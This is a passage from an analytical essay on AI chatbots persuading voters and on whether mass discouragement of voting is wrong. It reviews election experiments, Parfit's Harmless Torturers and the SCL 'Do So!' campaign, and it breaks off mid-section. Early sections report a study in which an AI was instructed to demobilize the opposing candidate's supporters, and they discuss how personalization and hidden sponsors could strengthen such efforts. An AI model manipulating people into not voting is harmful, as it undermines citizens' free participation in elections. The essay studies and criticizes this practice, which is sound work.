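*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments from three national elections. The American experiment, run before the 2024 presidential election, had 2,306 participants. Each participant rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, and their chance of voting on a similar scale. They chose the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about it. Then they had a three-round conversation with an AI that supported one of the candidates, and gave their ratings again.

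The AI had a second task, described in the instructions printed in the supplement. It was supposed to encourage partners who supported the same candidate to vote, and to make those who supported the other candidate less likely to vote. The instructions supplied several reasons for abstaining, and one of the sample replies in the supplement shows the AI discouraging a partner from voting. The American experiment was therefore partly a test of demobilization. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues instead told the AI not to try to influence the other side's turnout.

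Encouragement seemed to work, but discouragement did not. After talking to an AI that supported their candidate, Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.64 points higher than before, and Harris supporters 2.37 points higher. Ratings also rose slightly among people who talked to the other side's AI, by 0.41 points in one group and 0.23 in the other, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

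This is evidence against the idea that an AI can easily talk people out of voting. The confidence intervals extend only to falls of 0.41 and 0.74 points, so a large average drop in stated intention is very unlikely. But ordinary attack advertising probably lowers turnout by half a point at most, and the experiment could barely detect an effect of that size even if a point of stated likelihood were worth a point of turnout, which it is not. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee pointed out that the paper contained no direct measure of real behaviour such as turnout.

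Another problem with the scale is that at least half the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100, the highest possible answer, before the conversation. They couldn't go higher, so the experiment probably understates how well encouragement works. The scale can also hide a loss of enthusiasm, even though answers are free to fall, because someone who was passionately certain to vote and is now merely certain will answer 100 both times. More importantly, people who are certain to vote are a poor test of discouragement, because a campaign trying to lower turnout would look for occasional voters like Denise.

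Among people who started below 100, the choice of AI made a bigger difference. Trump supporters in this group ended up 4.0 points more likely to vote if they had talked to the pro-Trump AI rather than the pro-Harris one. For Harris supporters, the corresponding gap was 5.2 points. These results deserve some caution because Lin and colleagues looked at this split after the fact. Each gap also compares an AI arguing for voting with one arguing against it, so the gap alone can't show how much of the difference each AI caused.

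The American experiment didn't include a third group that talked to an AI about something unrelated, which would have settled this. People's answers to the same question drift even when nobody has persuaded them. In Canada, supporters of Mark Carney who began at 100 dropped by 1.2 points after talking to an AI that supported Carney and encouraged them to vote, probably because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down. Talking about politics for several minutes might also make people more inclined to vote, whatever the AI says. If it raised the average by a point and the discouragement lowered it by a point, the result would look the same as the one Lin and colleagues got.

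The discouragement was also fairly mild. The instructions called for a polite, positive conversation focused on the merits of the AI's candidate. In the sample reply, only part of one sentence is about voting, and the rest is about judges. A campaign that cared only about turnout could focus much more on discouraging people from voting, and it could return to the subject every day for a month.

So the null result shows that a short, courteous conversation, mostly about something else, doesn't noticeably reduce survey participants' stated willingness to vote. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a sustained effort aimed at people who were already unsure whether to vote.

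### Getting people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can change people's behaviour, at least when the behaviour is easy. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some participants talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while others talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The experiments counted actual signatures rather than stated intentions to sign. Participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and submit the form.

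The conversations averaged about seven minutes. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and found smaller effects in many of them, including some that used face-to-face canvassing.

The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero, though with so few versions, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. But other results point the same way. Instructing the AI to give people a lot of information was one of the best ways to change their opinions, but in the second experiment it was the worst of the eight strategies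 for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

This makes the many experiments that measured only attitudes a weaker basis for predicting AI's effect on turnout. An AI might affect whether Denise votes without changing her opinion of her candidate, or change her opinion without affecting whether she votes. The results also suggest that AI works best on people who already lean towards doing what it asks. If the same holds for abstention, the people most at risk are those who were already half inclined to stay home.

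That last step is a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues prompted people to act and never tried to discourage them from acting. Staying home takes no effort, so it should be easier to ask for than a signature. But discouraging a vote could also be harder, because participants could sign the petition within a minute of the conversation, while Denise would have to remain discouraged until the polls closed, with her friends, her union and her own party all urging her to vote. The message would also have to overcome the duty many people feel to vote, and few people feel a similar duty not to sign a petition.

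The participants were also paid to talk to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using AI in this way may be getting people to engage with it, and Chen and colleagues' cost figures suggest the same. A 19.7-point effect on people who agree to a seven-minute conversation falls to 0.17 points, averaged over everyone invited, if fewer than one in a hundred agree.

### How much tailoring adds

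Personalization can only help if people respond differently to the same message. If an argument about hospital funding moves nurses and farmers equally, a campaign gains nothing by sending it only to nurses. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that researchers have disputed whether people differ enough for tailoring to help, although most accept that it works in at least some settings. AI removes the practical obstacles to tailoring because it can write a separate message for each person and adjust to their replies, which makes it possible to test how much tailoring helps.

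So far, tailoring an AI message to its recipient seems to add little to its persuasive force. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than generic AI messages. In the *Science* study of 19 models, giving the AI personal information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade and telling it to use more facts both had much larger effects.

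Lin and colleagues tested personalization most directly in Poland, before the 2025 presidential election. Their 2,118 participants talked to an AI that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, or his rival Karol Nawrocki. In the standard version, the researchers told the AI which candidate the participant preferred, how likely they were to vote and which issue they cared about, and gave it detailed advice on how to argue. Other versions each removed one advantage. In one, the AI had to ignore the personal information and give reasons suited to a general audience. In another, it kept the personal information but lost most of the advice on style. In a third, it had to argue without facts.

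The table shows the effects, in points on the 100-point scales, for a participant with average starting answers. The first column is the gap in candidate preference between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the other's. The other columns show how much more likely people said they were to vote after talking to their own candidate's AI than after talking to the rival's.

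| Version of the AI | Candidate preference | Chance of voting, Trzaskowski supporters | Chance of voting, Nawrocki supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.9 | 4.4 | −2.0 |
| No personalization | 8.4 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| Personal information, little advice on style | 8.1 | −1.6 | 3.8 |
| No facts | 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The AI's effect on candidate preference fell by about a sixth without personalization, a drop that could be due to chance, and by more than three quarters without facts.

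In the second column, by contrast, the standard AI raised Trzaskowski supporters' stated chance of voting by 4.4 points, and the effect disappeared without personalization. The 5.2-point difference between the two versions was statistically significant. This is the best available evidence that personalization can matter more for turnout than for opinions, which would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that turnout and opinions respond to different things.

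Two results give reason to doubt this. Among Nawrocki supporters, dropping personalization seemed to help, though the change was not statistically significant. And the version in the third row, in which the AI still had all the personal information, did just as badly with Trzaskowski supporters as the version without any. If personalization were responsible for the 4.4 points, this version should have kept most of them. Perhaps the AI needs both personal information and advice on how to use it, or perhaps the result for Trzaskowski supporters is partly a fluke. The AI in Poland also never discouraged anyone from voting, so even a solid result would only be about encouragement.

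A small gain in a message's effect can be worthwhile if it costs nothing. Taken at face value, the Polish figures for candidate preference imply that a personalized message is nearly a fifth more effective than a generic one. If that also applied to discouragement, attack advertising that lowered turnout by half a percentage point would lower it by about 0.6 points when personalized. Among five million voters who saw it, the loss would grow from 25,000 votes to about 30,000, and the extra 5,000 could decide a close state. But the total would still depend far more on how many voters saw the message than on how well it was tailored to them.

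These experiments have mostly given the AI only a few survey answers. They can't show what it could do with years of someone's messages or browsing history, or with a long relationship in which the person came to trust it. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people form such attachments. A campaign would struggle to buy that kind of access.

### AI conversations in the 2026 campaign

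There is little public evidence that campaigns held persuasive AI conversations with large numbers of voters in 2026, and none that they used such conversations to discourage voting. Campaigns don't have to publish their scripts, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that this didn't happen. Survey data suggest how large the willing audience was. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people where they were likely to look for information about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from caucusai, reports that 15 percent said they were likely to use an AI chatbot, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 53 percent for social media.

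Fifteen percent of the electorate is a lot of people, but most of them would presumably go to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, whose answers a campaign doesn't control. To have the kind of conversation researchers have tested, the campaign would need to draw people to its own chatbot.

Those people would also be more suspicious than the participants in the experiments. Lin and colleagues told their American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. (A Nature Asia press release (2025) says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is hard to reconcile with the supplement.) Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make people more resistant, but believing that it is biased does. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it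 posed as a human. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with about 3,200 people in all, in which a short warning before the conversation reduced the AI's effect by about 46 percent. A candidate's name on a chatbot already serves as a kind of warning, so a campaign that wanted the full effect would have a reason to hide its involvement.

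The AI tools that researchers have tested on voters during elections mostly aim to inform them. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions about California's ballot measures in November 2024 using the official voter guide. It helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar guide tested on 2,474 voters in California and Texas the same year. That guide increased the number of people who said they intended to vote. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project planned a randomized trial of a chatbot that draws on information from local election officials, to be held in Montgomery County, Maryland, for the November 2026 midterms.

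No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned voters to receive discouraging messages from an AI and then checked official records to see who voted. Lin and colleagues tested such messages in an American experiment but did not check voting records. Afterwards, they told participants what the AI had been instructed to do and reminded them that voting is a crucial right and responsibility. This was the decent thing to do, but it would have spoiled any later comparison of turnout. A campaign could make that comparison by leaving a random group of voters out of its AI messaging, as Acronym did with its advertisements, and looking everyone up in the voter file a few months later. It could then estimate how many people it had kept from voting, but it would have good reason not to publish the result.

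## Should a message be judged only by what it says?

If a campaign made that comparison and learned that its AI messages had kept 25,000 people from voting, someone could accept the figure and still deny that the campaign had done anything wrong. On the content-only view, a message's legitimacy depends only on what it says, not on how many people received it, how many of them stayed home, or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

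One argument for judging a message only by what it says starts with a single conversation. A volunteer who has lost faith in both parties tells a voter, Denise, politely and sincerely, why he thinks neither candidate deserves her vote. This does her no wrong. He then says the same thing next door. Denise has still heard the same argument and is just as free to reject it, so the second conversation can't make the first one wrong, and neither can the five-millionth. Next, a campaign copies out his argument and mails it to other voters, and later it has an AI system write the letters. Each voter still gets an argument that the volunteer was entitled to make. If no single step makes a legitimate message illegitimate, five million machine-written letters are as legitimate as the conversation with Denise.

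Someone who holds this view can still condemn many messages. The call threatening Denise's job and the text with the wrong election date are wrong because of their content, and they would be wrong even if she were the only person who received them.

### The freedom to speak and to listen

American constitutional law treats the quantity of political speech similarly. In 1974, Congress capped candidates' campaign spending and limited most other people and groups to spending $1,000 a year on advocating the election or defeat of any one candidate. The Supreme Court struck down these limits in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Court noted that the $1,000 limit would make it a crime to place a single quarter-page advertisement about a candidate in a big-city newspaper.

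Supporters argued that the limits would make people's influence on elections more equal. The Court replied that restricting some people's speech to strengthen other people's voices was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". It accepted that the limits were neutral between ideas but held that capping the amount of speech still burdens it. A campaign that sends five million letters can give the same reply to anyone who complains that it drowns out smaller speakers.

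The Court was deciding only what the government may forbid, so its decision doesn't settle whether mass discouragement is legitimate. Unequal influence also isn't the main complaint about demobilization. A critic of the five million letters might accept the campaign outspending everyone if it spent the money on winning votes. The Court also considered more than the words of a message. It upheld a duty to disclose spending on explicit calls to elect or defeat a candidate, partly because voters learn about a candidate from seeing who supports him.

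The listener's freedom gives the content-only view better support, especially when a machine writes the message. Denise has her own interest in hearing reasons for and against voting, wherever they come from, and in making up her own mind, so nobody needs to decide whether an AI system has freedom of speech. Shielding her from a bad argument for abstaining would imply that she can't handle it.

Denise's decision to stay home also affects everyone who shares her interests, since they lose a vote, but that harm alone isn't enough to condemn talking her out of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) reports a similar argument that the philosopher Christopher Freiman made in a debate about selling votes. Paying someone to vote a certain way harms third parties, but so does persuading her with a good argument, and hardly anyone thinks that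 makes persuasion wrong. If harm to Denise's allies were enough to condemn talking her out of voting, it would also condemn talking her into switching sides, which shifts the margin against them by two votes instead of one.

### Is it wrong to abstain?

If Denise had a serious duty to vote, the volunteer would be urging her to do something wrong. The philosopher Jason Brennan denies that she has one. His book *The Ethics of Voting* rejects the common view that everyone ought to vote and that voting is better than abstaining, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Bet On It's *When Is It Wrong To Vote?* quotes a paper in which Brennan compares voting to becoming a parent or a surgeon, because nobody has to do it but anyone who does must do it responsibly.

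Surveys cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that most citizens disagree with Brennan, as do most moral and political philosophers. Eric Beerbohm argued in 2012 that representatives act in citizens' names, so a citizen who refuses to vote against injustice becomes complicit in it. Julia Maskivker argues that well-informed people should vote because doing so can help others and takes very little effort. Kevin Elliott bases his argument on representation, because politicians may neglect or misunderstand the interests of groups that don't vote, according to a critique of his work, *Voting, Representation, and Institutions* (Saunders 2025).

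Brennan replies that arguments of this kind show at most that citizens should do something useful for society, and voting is one of many ways to do that. Denise is a nurse, so she may already be doing her share. Maskivker answers that she could both work as a nurse and vote.

The content-only view doesn't depend on Brennan winning this debate outright, because people may argue in public against a supposed duty that they sincerely reject. But even if Brennan is right, it doesn't follow that campaigns may discourage Denise from voting. She does nothing wrong if she skips a job interview, but a rival applicant who talks her out of going so that he can get the job may have treated her badly, even if everything he told her was true. Brennan's reasons for abstaining also apply to careless and ignorant voters of every party, while a campaign discourages the ones who would vote against it.

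Part of Brennan's theory creates a problem for the content-only view. A single careless vote almost never changes a result, so he needs to explain why casting it is wrong. He imagines a firing squad of 100 people about to shoot an innocent child, where any one bullet would kill her, and asks whether a bystander may fire a 101st shot. The extra shot would change nothing, but most people think firing it would be wrong. Brennan explains this by arguing that people should not take part in a collective harm even when they make no difference to it. Anyone who accepts that principle can't assume that a discouraging message is innocent because it has no effect by itself. The principle doesn't establish that a demobilization campaign is a collective harm, but it allows objections based on the combined effect of many messages, which the content-only view was supposed to rule out.

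Boycotts support the content-only view more directly. When a government stages a rigged election to look legitimate, staying home can deny it the turnout it wants, and some people also boycott elections that are merely flawed. A boycott needs numbers, because one person who stays home just looks apathetic. If reaching many people could make an acceptable call to abstain wrongful, a boycott would become less legitimate as it succeeded, which is absurd. Any objection to mass discouragement therefore has to allow for boycotts. It might matter, though, that boycott organizers normally give up their own votes, whereas a campaign that discourages Denise expects its own supporters to turn out.

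### Knowing the rule in advance

The volunteer can check his words before he says them, but he has no way to know how many other people will make the same argument that week. A rule that depended on the total would leave him guessing whether his next conversation would break it.

In *Buckley*, the Court faced a related problem about meaning and motive. It found the 1974 law's phrase "relative to" a candidate too vague for a criminal statute, so it read the law as covering only messages that explicitly urge a candidate's election or defeat. Quoting *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), it noted that a speaker has to "hedge and trim" when his liability depends on how his listeners understand him and what others infer about his intentions.

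That is a good reason for officials not to punish people for their motives, but a weaker reason to ignore motives when judging whether someone has acted well. The Court was worried about uncertainty over what a prosecutor might infer, whereas a campaign knows its own purpose before it speaks, probably better than anyone else does, and can test how an audience will take a message before sending it.

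### What counts as content

"What a message says" could mean the words alone, the words as this recipient will understand them, or the words together with the sender's purpose. These meanings can differ. If Denise's ward manager says he'll be interested to see who takes time off on election day, his words contain no threat, but Denise needs her job and takes them as one.

| Case | Words alone | Words as the recipient understands them | Words and the sender's purpose |
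|---|---|---|---|
| A caller threatens Denise's job | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A text gives her a false election date | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the sender means to mislead |
| Her manager makes his remark | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong if he means to frighten her |
| The rival campaign shows her an attack on her candidate | Permitted | Permitted | Wrong if the aim is to keep her home |
| An activist openly urges her to boycott the election | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on which aims count as bad |

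Judging a message only by its words is simple, but it excuses the manager, and almost anyone can phrase a threat politely. Section 11(b) also considers more than the words, since it tests for intimidating effect.

Taking Denise's understanding into account resolves the manager's case. Because people misread things, the fair test is how a sender should expect the particular recipient to understand the message. Under this test, the same sentence can be harmless to one reader and threatening to another, so the volunteer who is free to say something to Denise is not necessarily free to say it to everybody. The attack advertisement still passes, because Denise understands it correctly. Kim and colleagues counted an attack on Clinton as suppression only if a Democrat saw it. The advertisement meant the same thing to a Republican, so they were judging it by its likely effect or purpose.

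To condemn the attack advertisement, a critic has to appeal to its purpose and then say which purposes are bad. Wanting people not to vote is too broad a test, because the activist wants that too. A more precise test is whether the sender aims to gain from the audience not voting, which would condemn the rival campaign but not the activist. However, campaigns have mixed aims, and may run the same advertisement hoping that some viewers will switch sides and others will stay home. It's also hard to call this a content-only view if the volunteer and the rival campaign can send identical words and only the campaign acts wrongly.

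None of the three readings makes it matter how many people receive a message or what it cost to write.

### The "Do So!" campaign

In 2010, an elderly man in Trinidad named Percy Villafana crossed his arms to stop the prime minister, Patrick Manning, from coming onto his property to campaign. The gesture made the news. Then what looked like a youth protest spread the slogan "Do So!" through graffiti, billboards and music videos, suggesting to young people that they should cross their arms too and stay out of politics.

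Delić and Bassant report in *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad* that the campaign was the work of SCL, the British company that later became the parent of Cambridge Analytica. Sven Hughes, then SCL's head of elections, told them that he had drawn up the artwork in his hotel room. It showed a pair of crossed black arms on the yellow of the opposition coalition led by the United National Congress (UNC). Hughes said that he and a colleague, Alexander Nix, had agreed the plan in the office of Jack Warner, a UNC member of parliament and a vice-president of FIFA, football's world governing body. He also said that Warner paid for it. In leaked emails, Warner's lawyer sent SCL a list of marginal constituencies to concentrate on and arranged a payment of $62,000. SCL hoped the campaign would win it a contract worth $4 million or $5 million, but it never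 got the contract.

In a recording that a 2019 Netflix documentary made public, Nix said the aim was to increase apathy. He said young Trinidadians of African descent would join in and not vote, while those of Indian descent, among whom the UNC was more popular, would vote because their parents told them to. If he was right, SCL didn't need to choose who saw the message or change it for different readers, because the two groups would react differently to the same message.

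There is good evidence that SCL ran the campaign for one side. Hughes took part in the campaign, and the emails support his account of the money. Global Voices reported that one of the coalition parties, the Congress of the People, later admitted to "discussions and some engagement" with SCL. According to Delić and Bassant, Warner had denied involvement for years, and when they reached him by phone he said he was not interested in discussing it.

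The evidence about the campaign's purpose is more mixed. Hughes denies that it targeted voters by race and says it encouraged people to stand up to Manning's government. Nix was boasting and may have exaggerated how cunning the plan was. But a polling report that SCL wrote for the UNC describes the campaign as focusing on Afro-Trinidadian voters, which is hard to reconcile with Hughes's denial. Stabroek News' *Digital deceptions* (2018) also cites a Bloomberg report on sales documents in which SCL boasted of graffiti in Trinidad that "ostensibly" came from young people. The client could then announce a platform that seemed to respond to the slogans. If that was the same campaign, its purpose was at least partly to make the client look responsive to young people.

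There is very little evidence that "Do So!" kept anyone from voting. Overall turnout rose from 66.2 percent in 2007 to 69.9 percent in 2010. It could still have fallen among young Afro-Trinidadians, but Nix's boast is weak evidence that it did. The opposition's victory also has a simpler explanation. In 2007, its two main parties ran separately and won only 15 of the 41 seats, despite taking nearly 53 percent of the vote between them. In 2010, they ran in a coalition that won 29 seats with 60 percent of the vote.

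### The hidden sponsor

"Do So!" is a hard case for the content-only view even if it had no effect. The slogan contained no threat or false statement, and a group of students could have painted it on the same walls and committed nothing worse than vandalism. People object because a political consultancy was running the campaign while students appeared to be running it.

A defender of the view can reply that the false appearance was part of the content. Young people who took the slogan for a protest by others like themselves believed something untrue, and SCL's sales documents suggest that it wanted its graffiti to look like the work of young people. On this reading, the campaign lied about its source without stating the lie, although an attentive voter might have guessed the source because the posters were in the coalition's yellow. This objection doesn't condemn anonymity in general, since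 an unsigned leaflet withholds its author's identity without implying a false one. The Russian operatives who posed as a Black American group in 2016 are an easier case, because they gave their page a false identity, and even a critic who looks only at the words can object to that.

The deception about "Do So!" mattered because the campaign asked people to join a protest. If a stranger sends Denise an argument about trade policy, she can assess it without knowing who wrote it. But part of her reason for joining a protest is that people in her position are already making a sacrifice by refusing to vote. She loses that reason if the sponsor is a party that gains from every refusal. One of the main arguments for the content-only view was her right to hear an argument and decide for herself, and here that right gives her a complaint against the sender.

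A defender of this view can object to hidden sponsors, but must then give up part of the premise and accept that a different sender can make the volunteer's words wrong. The defender can still say that a message that is truthful and honest about its source is legitimate, no matter how many people receive it or what wrote it.

Disclosure rules are the obvious remedy, but the rule in *Buckley* would probably not have covered a campaign like this if an outside group had run it. The Court read the law to require such a group to report only its spending on messages that expressly urged the election or defeat of an identified candidate, and "Do So!" urged neither.

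### What campaign ethicists object to

Philosophers have written less about campaigning than about voting. Beerbohm (2016) remarks in *The Ethics of Electioneering* that democratic theorists have not scrutinized the activities leading up to election day. The main writers on campaigning do not judge a message by its words alone.

Beerbohm focuses on the relationship between candidates and voters. Candidates make promises and vouch for the truth of what they say, which gives voters something to hold them to. According to Bagg and Tranvik's *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, he concludes that candidates must not lie, bullshit, pander, sling mud or be strategically ambiguous, because all of these can betray the trust they ask for. That would rule out many of the attack advertisements that a content-only view allows. It would presumably also rule out "Do So!", since voters can't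 hold a sponsor to account without knowing it exists.

In *A Polarization-Containing Ethics of Campaign Advertising*, Mráz (2023) considers the companies that carry political advertisements. He argues that transparency is not enough to contain the kind of polarization in which people stop treating opponents as legitimate, and he would prohibit targeted political advertising online. He is concerned with polarization rather than turnout, but his ban would apply even to a truthful advertisement because of how it reached its audience.

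Bagg and Tranvik think Beerbohm's list is too demanding. Rivals will never agree on what counts as mudslinging, so they can't enforce a norm against it, and a decent candidate who gives it up alone may lose to someone worse. Bagg and Tranvik allow candidates to expose each other's character flaws and past indiscretions, but say that ethical candidates should not pursue strategies "based on demobilizing opposition voters". In their view, candidates should address their opponents' supporters and ask for their votes, even when unlikely to get them, because ignoring a group can imply that its members don't count.

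This reason is appealing, and it explains what is wrong with sorting voters into a group called Deterrence. But Bagg and Tranvik write only one sentence about demobilization, and their rule fits poorly with their own demand for norms that rivals can enforce. An attack on a candidate's character looks the same whether the sponsor hopes to win Denise over or keep her home. The two sides might agree that a campaign had broken the rule if one of its officials boasted about it, as the Trump official did in 2016, but officials rarely boast about this.

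Their rule also applies to a candidate's overall strategy, which consists of many messages. Under it, the volunteer on Denise's doorstep does nothing wrong, but a campaign that sends his argument in letters to five million of its opponent's supporters does. A defender of the content-only view will ask which of those letters was the first wrong one.

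## Can many permissible messages add up to suppression?

The aggregate-effect argument holds that messages that are permissible one by one can be wrong together because of their combined effect. A critic of the five million letters can argue that the campaign made a single decision, to send them all, and that this decision was wrong because of what it would do to turnout. She doesn't have to find the first wrong letter. The argument has three premises.

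1. A campaign's discouraging messages are parts of one plan, which the campaign chose as a whole.
2. The plan will foreseeably keep enough chosen voters from voting to matter.
3. Carrying out such a plan is wrong, even if each message in it would be permissible by itself.

If all of this is true, the campaign has suppressed votes in the narrow, wrongful sense, even though the volunteer on Denise's doorstep could have told her everything the campaign did. A campaign with a budget and a mailing list plainly has a plan, and whether that plan removes enough votes to matter is mostly arithmetic. It is harder to decide whether removing them by lawful persuasion is wrong at all.

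### The Harmless Torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for thinking that tiny effects can add up to a serious wrong in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together the turns leave him in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they used to.

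Parfit is attacking the belief that an act can't be wrong because of its effects on other people if none of them could notice those effects. This belief implies that no turn of the switch in the Bad Old Days was wrong, and therefore that the torturers never did anything wrong. The step-by-step defence of the letters similarly goes from one innocent letter to the next and concludes that all five million are innocent. By the same reasoning, the torturer did nothing wrong, since his victim can't identify the first cruel turn of the switch either. So the reasoning is unreliable, even if its conclusion about the letters is true.

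The comparison is imperfect because all the turns of one switch hurt the same person, whereas the letters go to five million different people, none of whom suffers the combined harm. If anyone suffers it, it is the people who share Denise's interests and now have fewer votes on their side. A letter also can't reduce Denise's voting by an imperceptible amount, because she either votes or stays home. If a campaign lowers turnout by half a percentage point, 199 people in 200 do what they would have done anyway.

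Parfit's discussion of small chances fits this case better. Engineers shouldn't ignore even a one-in-a-million chance that a reactor component fails today. If there are many reactors, each with many such components, they will soon run that risk a million times and should expect a catastrophe. Similarly, a campaign can't excuse itself by pointing out that each letter will probably make no difference.

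Parfit shows that the torturers act wrongly by showing that they are responsible for severe pain, which everyone agrees is bad. But people disagree about whether it is bad for a campaign to persuade its opponent's supporters to stay home. Parfit wasn't writing about campaigns, and extending his cases to turnout is an inference that doesn't settle this disagreement.

### One author or five million

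The torturer of the Bad Old Days is easier to condemn than a Harmless Torturer, because he causes all of one victim's pain himself. Parfit considered two explanations of what a Harmless Torturer does wrong. The first is that he adds a little to the suffering of each of a thousand people, which adds up to as much suffering as he used to cause. This explanation assumes that pain can get worse by amounts nobody can feel, and some people deny that it can. The second is that he knowingly belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering.

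To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagined that only one torturer comes to work one day, when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once and makes no noticeable difference. Parfit was inclined to think that this torturer also acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so in 1984 he preferred the explanation based on what the group does together.

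Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he described as very rough, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He argued that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame.

This retraction does little damage to the case against a campaign that sends all five million letters. Such a campaign resembles the torturer of the Bad Old Days, because the total is the result of its own decision. (A campaign is itself a group, but one with managers who approve the plan.)

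Suppose that five million people, unprompted, each tell one neighbour that neither candidate deserves a vote. Turnout might fall just as far. But nobody planned the combined effect, and most of the five million don't know that others are doing the same. Even Parfit's 1984 principle wouldn't apply to them, because it covers only people who know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way.

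The case is harder when ten unconnected groups each send half a million letters to supporters of the same candidate. Each group plans its own letters, but no one plans all five million. A critic has to either object to each group's letters separately or rely on the claim about groups that Parfit abandoned. Cheap AI writing probably makes this case more common, because more groups can afford to send the letters.

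The word "chosen" in the second premise keeps the argument from condemning every boycott. Activists who ask everyone to sit out a rigged election, including people who agree with them, plan to lower turnout, but they don't single out voters who would vote against them.

### Wisconsin in 2016

Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in Wisconsin by 22,748 votes (1,405,284 to 1,382,536), according to the Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Wisconsin Recount Completed Ahead of Schedule* (2016). The number of Clinton supporters a campaign would have to reach to remove that many votes is the margin divided by the fall in turnout per person exposed.

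The answer is about 1.2 million people if we use the 1.86-point gap that Kim and colleagues found among people who saw suppression advertisements. It rises to about 7.6 million if we use the 0.3-point fall estimated among Trump leaners in the Acronym experiment. That is more than Wisconsin's whole electorate, which has 4,340,567 voting-age citizens according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Citizen Voting-Age Population*.

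Only Clinton's supporters were useful targets, so the relevant pool is smaller than the whole electorate. If they turned out at 67.75 percent, the rate in Kim and colleagues' unexposed group, Wisconsin had about 2.04 million of them. This is a rough inference, but it sets an upper limit on what a campaign could have achieved.

| Fall in turnout among people exposed | People a campaign must reach to remove 22,748 votes | Votes removed if it reaches all 2.04 million Clinton supporters |
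|---|---|---|
| 1.86 points | 1.2 million | 38,000 |
| 0.5 points | 4.5 million | 10,000 |
| 0.3 points | 7.6 million | 6,000 |

With the pessimistic effect, a campaign would have had to reach about three in five Clinton supporters to remove 22,748 votes, which is a lot but not absurd. Even if it had reached all of them, it would have needed an effect of about 1.1 points, which is larger than the effects that seem plausible for ordinary attack advertising.

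These figures are numbers of people, not messages. Both studies measured exposure to advertising over weeks or months, so it doesn't follow that 1.2 million letters would have been enough.

The ceiling weakens the argument that AI is dangerous here mainly because of scale. Once a campaign has reached everyone on the other side, it can raise the total only by having a larger effect on each person. Repeated messages might do that, up to a point. Cheaper writing alone doesn't, and the gains from personalization measured so far are too small to raise the total much. If personalization increased a half-point effect by a fifth, the campaign would remove about 12,000 votes in Wisconsin instead of 10,000.

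In a closer election, much smaller numbers would be enough. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If its messages lowered turnout by 0.3 percentage points, a campaign could remove that many votes by reaching about 179,000 people.

The Wisconsin figures also show that the objection to demobilization can't be only about who wins. Because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, a campaign could have cancelled the margin by converting 11,374 people instead of keeping 22,748 at home. If demobilization were wrong because it changes the result, converting a voter would be twice as bad as keeping one at home. Hardly anyone believes that, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with removing votes in particular.

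### Getting out the vote

Campaigns and civic groups also change results by *raising* turnout, and they do it in the same way, with small effects on many people.

On 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote at the top of their news feeds. It included a link to find a polling place, a button to announce "I Voted" and pictures of friends who had pressed it. Another 611,000 users, chosen at random, got the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 got no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million of the users to public voting records.

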